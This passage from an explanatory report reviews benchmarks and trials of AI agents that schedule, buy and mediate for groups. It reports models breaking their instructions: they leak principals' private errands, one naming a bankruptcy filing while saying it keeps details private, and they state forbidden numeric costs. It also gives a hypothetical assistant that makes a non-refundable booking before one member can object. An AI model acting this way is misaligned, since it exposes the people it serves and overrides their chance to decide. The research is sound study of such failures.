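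Ben loses here because his own agent stays silent, and GPT-5.4 Mini's principals probably lost out the same way. The excess cost of 1.49 measures the burden they themselves bore beyond their share in the solver's schedule. An agent's silence can also shift the burden to other people. If Cho's agent calls 14:00 impossible when Cho would only have to move something minor, Ana's agent might book 9:00 and leave Ben to rearrange his morning.

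CalBench measures fairness by how far each agent's excess cost is from the average in its game. At 9:00, the excess costs are −1 for Ana, 3 for Ben and 0 for Cho, which average 0.67. Ben is therefore 2.33 from the average, Ana 1.67 and Cho 0.67. Across the seven models, the average distance ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 with equal costs, and from 0.63 for Llama to 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini with varied costs.

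This measure treats the solver's division of the burden as fair, although the solver only minimizes the total burden. If the schedule with the lowest total made Ben move something for every meeting and Ana for none, agents that followed it exactly would get a perfect fairness score. Ben might reasonably find that unfair over a year of meetings. A group that wanted to prevent this would have to keep a record of who had given way before, and that record would itself reveal something about people's calendars.

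The agents' instructions may have contributed to the silence, because they told agents to describe difficulty in words and not to share costs as numbers. GPT-5.4 Mini could still have written that a slot was very hard to move. Vague wording is also a problem, because "not ideal" could describe a commitment with a displayed cost of 10 or of 100. In a separate set of 504 games, with the same model playing all five agents, CalBench counted 311 cases of what it calls "qualitative flattening", in which an agent moved a commitment with a displayed cost of 100 or more.

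A few agreed labels, such as "free", "easy to move" and "hard to move", would probably work better than either numbers or free-form text. In Ana's meeting, marking Ben's 9:00 as "hard to move" and his 14:00 as "free" would be enough to find the best time without revealing his reasons.

### What the agents gave away

The agents disclosed some information about other people. In the 504 games with a single model, CalBench used keywords to search 36,858 direct messages and found 6,971 that seemed to pass on another agent's availability. Some of this is useful, because agents that talk in pairs have to pass information along. But if Ben tells Ana that he is free at 14:00 and Ana's agent repeats it to someone outside the meeting, Ben no longer controls who knows. Another 1,757 messages appeared to pass on someone else's costs or errands. In 797, an agent stated a cost as a number, which the instructions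 prohibited, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 712 of those.

The reasons behind appointments are usually more sensitive than the times. CalBench gave each errand a description that nobody needed for scheduling, such as an intake session at an eating-disorder clinic. It reported no leaks of these descriptions in the main benchmark, but keyword searches of the single-model games found 35. It then tested the agents under pressure by instructing one to probe the others for details.

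The paper prints 22 messages from that test as leaks, 12 by Gemini 3 Flash and 10 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one message about which of its principal's errands could move, Flash listed a babysitter interview, a choir rehearsal and a history lecture. In another, it wrote that it couldn't share a slot's exact details, then added that the slot involved a journalist. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it wanted "to keep things simple and avoid sharing private calendar details", but in the same sentence it named the errand it offered to move, preparation for a bankruptcy filing.

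At least one of the 22 looks like a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused to share "private meeting details", and the search seems to have matched the words "private meeting". The bankruptcy message is harder to excuse. The model evidently had the instruction in view when it disobeyed, so stronger wording might not have helped.

Programs using IMAP, SD-MAP or DSM can't mention a bankruptcy, because their fixed message formats have no place for it. A language model could read Ben's calendar, assign the costs and pass only those to such a program. This would keep his reasons private, though IMAP would still give Ana's program his whole list of costs.

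Cryptographers have worked on hiding the costs as well. *A Faithful Mechanism for Privacy-Sensitive Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2020) cites 2005 work by Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama on reaching agreement without revealing private information. A simple method can find the lowest total without exposing anyone's list. For 14:00, Ana's program adds a secret random number, say 50, to her cost of 1 and sends 51 to Ben's program. Ben's program adds his 0 and sends 51 to Cho's, which adds 1 and returns 52 to Ana's. Ana's program subtracts 50 and gets the total of 2. The programs repeat this for each slot, with a new random number each time, to find the one with the lowest total.

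Ana's program can then determine that Ben and Cho have a combined cost of 1 at 14:00, but not which of them has it. This method fails if Ana's and Cho's programs share their numbers, since together they can calculate what Ben's added. It also makes lying easier, because nobody can see that Ben's costs are suspiciously high every week. CalBench avoids that problem by assuming that agents report truthfully. In practice, checking for exaggeration would require looking at the calendars that the protocol is supposed to hide.

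## Applying the record to other group decisions

Ana, Ben and Cho might also want an assistant to plan a weekend away, divide a budget or buy something to share. The more those jobs resemble finding a meeting time, the more the evidence from scheduling applies to them. Scheduling is easier than most group decisions because it has few options, software can check whether an option is possible, each person can refuse, and mistakes are usually easy to undo.

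### What makes scheduling unusual

A one-hour meeting that starts on the hour or half-hour between 9:00 and 16:00 has 75 possible times in a working week, and a program can score them all. A weekend trip with ten possible towns, twenty hotels in each, five ways to travel and four activities out of thirty has more than 27 million versions. No ballot can list them all, so the assistant's shortlist determines much more of the outcome than it does in scheduling, and people can't easily tell what it left out.

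Having so many options also makes it hard to judge how good the result is. *CalBench* could compare each person's burden with their burden in the best possible schedule. But *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had to report travellers' satisfaction as raw points, because there were too many possible itineraries to find the best one.

In their test, an assistant plans 650 trips in China, each in a group chat with simulated travellers. Every traveller has a private list of things they must have, would prefer, would avoid or would reject. A plan earns 2 points for including a "must", for example, and loses 1 for including something the traveller would avoid. The travellers volunteer nothing unless the assistant addresses them or violates a strong preference, so the assistant has to ask. DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded 64% of the travellers' wishes correctly, and the other eight models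 recorded 31% or less. Newer models probably ask more. But asking matters more for trips than for meetings, because a scheduler can book a time Ben can make without asking what he likes, while a trip planned without asking may include little that he wants.

For every model, the least satisfied traveller's points averaged less than 55% of the most satisfied traveller's. Part of that gap may come from the scoring rather than from unfairness, because someone with more wishes can probably earn more points.

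Software can check a meeting time against calendars, and it can check a trip too, though a trip can fail in many more ways. Cheng and colleagues' program ran nine checks on transport, lodging, timing and costs, and no model produced plans that passed all nine for more than 12% of trips. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) describes a simpler simulation in which three travellers planned an outing with a fixed time window and a budget of $100 each. Two of the five models never proposed an itinerary that broke those limits. An assistant could run the checks itself and repair a plan before anyone pays for it.

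Budgets are harder to check. Software can confirm that the amounts add up, but nobody can be sure in advance whether Ben's team can do its work on $40,000. The assistant must rely largely on what Ben tells it, and he has a reason to exaggerate his team's needs. People can also exaggerate when scheduling a meeting, but their calendars provide at least some evidence.

Refusing also gives a person less power in other group decisions than it does in scheduling. Nobody can make Ben attend a meeting at an hour he has refused, although Ana can hold it without him. If a manager cuts the budget of Ben's team, Ben can't decline the cut. He can refuse to go on a trip with friends, but then he misses it, and they may press him to agree.

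Kikuta's simulation included this kind of pressure. A majority vote could adopt an itinerary, but the meeting ended early only if all three travellers said they were satisfied. When their tastes conflicted, 47 of 50 meetings still ended in agreement. A language model acting as judge then rated 17 of the 150 travellers as dissatisfied, compared with one of 150 when their tastes matched. In one meeting, the other two travellers kept rejecting Elena's proposals until one of them urged her to finish. She accepted an itinerary that she later scored 3 out of 10. The travellers were small models playing roles, but people also give in to end a discussion. In scheduling, agreeing to a time at least shows that the person can attend.

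Finally, moving a meeting usually takes a few emails and some goodwill, but booking the wrong non-refundable flight loses the fare. The redesigned Electric Elves agents usually asked their user, waited, and decided alone if no reply came, which makes sense if a wrong guess does little more harm than a delay. An assistant about to buy non-refundable tickets should normally let the offer expire if nobody answers. A refundable booking is safer because, like a meeting, it can still be changed.

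### Buying compared with scheduling

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench shows how much results can change when the same models do a different job. In its marketplace half, an agent buys one product for its user from a seller's agent. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a lower private minimum, so a deal is always possible. Outcome optimality, the measure from the calendar test, becomes:

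(buyer's maximum − price paid) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 gives the buyer 5% of the $40 between those two prices. Microsoft Research found that all four models scored at or near zero on this measure, although nearly every deal closed. In the calendar test, the same models scored far higher, though still below the midpoint on average.

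Carelessness explains only some of the bad prices. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on both diligence and price in 95% of its purchases. The other three models got a bad price in roughly 90% of their purchases despite negotiating diligently by the benchmark's standard.

The opening offers don't explain the gap either, since in both tests the other side began with something the user couldn't accept. A likelier cause is that prices can change in tiny steps. If the seller comes down from $110 to $99, an agent that accepts the first affordable price gets almost nothing. The calendar test had a limited number of free slots, and an assistant that picked at random among three evenly spaced ones would average 0.5. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring scale rather than a difference in skill.

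The agents also had different information. The calendar assistant had its user's value for every slot, which was enough to decide which to request first. The buyer's agent had its own maximum but had to estimate the lowest price the seller would accept, and the maximum is a poor first offer. Before training, the small model that Hua and colleagues used made first offers averaging 95.6% of the buyer's maximum, and 62% of its opening messages revealed that maximum or mentioned a budget limit. After training, the average first offer fell to 36.1%, the disclosures almost stopped, and the model's score rose from 0.174 to 0.838.

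In their adapted version of the benchmark, four GPT models scored higher as buyers (0.727 to 0.985) than on calendars (0.573 to 0.702), so buying may not always be harder for these agents. GPT-4.1, which got almost nothing in Microsoft Research's marketplace, scored 0.804 as a buyer. The sellers or the instructions presumably differed, and a seller that gives way easily could explain the whole reversal. Together, the two sets of results show that an agent's calendar score is a poor guide to how it will do as a buyer.

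Hua and colleagues' training experiments support the same conclusion. Teaching the small model to negotiate meeting times raised its calendar score but left its marketplace score almost unchanged, at 0.172. Its scores fell from 0.318 to 0.167 for haggling over second-hand goods and from 0.479 to 0.311 for negotiating job offers.

A group purchase adds a problem that neither version tests. If Ana, Ben and Cho buy a tent together, their assistant negotiates with one seller for three people with different spending limits. It could get an excellent price and still leave Cho with a share too high to afford.

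### Mediators and shared assistants

An assistant can also help a group's members negotiate with each other. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a project with Microsoft, tested such mediators on six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training. In one, a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new medicine. Each case has several parties and topics, and each party starts with its own ranking of the options. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties.

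The mediator followed the conversation and decided when to speak. A generic version had simple instructions, while a "socially intelligent" version looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and communication breakdowns, drafted three possible responses and chose the most promising. GPT-4.1 ran both mediators in the main comparison and scored how much each pair of parties agreed. The table shows how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations.

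| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set style | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The socially intelligent mediator added almost 4 points compared with no mediator, both when the parties competed and when they were accommodating. Its lead over the generic mediator was largest when they competed. When they avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. The team's later summary for Microsoft, *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2026), emphasizes the competitive cases and the socially intelligent mediator's speed in them. But when parties avoided difficult topics, that mediator was also much faster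 than the generic one and did slightly worse.

Agreement is an incomplete measure of success. The score includes a cooperative tone and willingness to compromise but doesn't record who gave way, so a mediator could score well by persuading the weakest party to give in. A drop in agreement can also be useful if someone has finally admitted to an objection. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason their ratings of the mediator's skill barely correlated with whether agreement then improved.

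Trials with real people have mostly studied groups whose members want the same thing. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 138 groups of three tried to pick the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each person held some facts that the others lacked, and everyone earned a bonus if all three voted for the right candidate. In some groups, an assistant that didn't know the answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. These groups chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without the assistant.

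Some groups shared one assistant that wrote to everybody, while in others each member had an assistant that wrote privately. Both arrangements produced 26 correct decisions in 46 groups, but people rated the shared assistant higher. Some people with private assistants disliked not seeing the same messages as their teammates. This is modest evidence that a shared assistant should let everyone see its messages, at least when nobody has an interest to protect.

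*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), an earlier and larger trial, split 281 groups among four conditions: no facilitator, a single message urging people to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o. GPT-4o got the least active members more involved, and its groups shared more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. Córdova and colleagues did find an improvement, which could be due to their newer model, different task or use of arguments against hasty agreement. Both tasks had a correct answer, and Córdova and colleagues leave open whether such an assistant would help with decisions that usually don't, such as planning a trip or a budget.

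Commercial products don't fill this gap. OpenAI launched group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, suggesting them for planning weekend trips, finding a restaurant to suit everyone and settling debates with an "impartial referee" (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI, 2025). On 9 July 2026, it stopped letting people create or join them. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product, and its announcement, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, includes no figures on how groups fared.

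Anthropic's Claude Tag works inside the workplace chat program Slack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in a channel that Claude has joined can give it tasks. Colleagues don't have equal control over it, however, because an administrator sets its permissions for each channel, as Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains. A member who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow that.

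### Which conclusions carry over

The scheduling record supports fairly direct conclusions about other agents that work for one side, such as one that books a restaurant for Bob and his clients. Cal favoured Bob because it had his preferences, drew up the options from them and worked for him as the customer, and none of these reasons depended on calendars. A restaurant agent built the same way will probably offer places Bob likes and learn about Alice's tastes only when she refuses one. The record doesn't show how large Bob's advantage will be. If Alice has her own agent, Bob's may also give too much away, as Microsoft Research's buyer agents did.

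The advantage also depended on who could propose options. In Kikuta's simulated meetings, where all three travellers could propose itineraries, speaking first was a handicap unless their tastes matched. The second and third speakers had more of their proposals accepted, perhaps because they had already heard the others' objections.

The record is weak evidence about shared assistants with equal principals. The nearest products were x.ai's instant scheduling between customers, whose rule for settling conflicts apparently never became public, and Clockwise, whose users shared an employer. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies one assistant with several principals, but it tests whether the assistant follows priorities that someone else has set. It leaves to future work the general problem of weighing people's preferences against each other, which an assistant with equal principals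 would have to solve.

Scheduling shows the problems a shared assistant would face, such as scores that mean different things to different people and members who don't reply. But there is little evidence that any assistant handles these problems well for people with equal authority and conflicting wishes.

### Checking a group assistant

Someone judging a group assistant could ask what result each person got, what burden each bore, what the assistant revealed about them, whether they could object in time, and whom it asked when it was unsure. It is best to ask each person about their result privately, since people may publicly accept a plan they dislike.

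Suppose Ana asks an assistant in a group chat to arrange a weekend away with Ben and Cho. It finds a house on the coast for $300 each and a city flat for $180 each. Unsure whether $300 is too much, it asks Ana, who says it's fine. Ben agrees too. Cho doesn't answer for a day, and the assistant makes a non-refundable booking for the house. Afterwards, each of them rates both options from 0 to 10.

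| | Ana | Ben | Cho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the house (the flat) | 9 (6) | 7 (7) | 3 (8) |
| Burden | One message | Six messages and all the driving | An unpaid day off work |
| Revealed to the group | Nothing | A food allergy | Cho's wish to spend under $200 |
| Chance to object before payment | Yes | Yes | One day, during a work shift |
| Asked about the price | Yes | No | No |

The assistant could truthfully report that it had booked a trip within a day and that nobody had objected. But the flat's ratings would have totalled 21 rather than 19, and the lowest would have been 6 rather than 3. Knowing about Ben's allergy was useful for choosing restaurants, but the group didn't need to know which of them wanted to spend less.

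The assistant was right to ask about the price, but it asked the wrong person. It should have asked all three friends privately for their maximum before it searched, and then shown only options that everyone could afford. If it still needed to hold a place while Cho was at work, it could have made a refundable booking and waited for all three to accept. One weekend isn't enough to tell whether the assistant regularly favours Ana, so the friends would have to repeat the check over several trips to see whether Cho usually gets the worst outcome.
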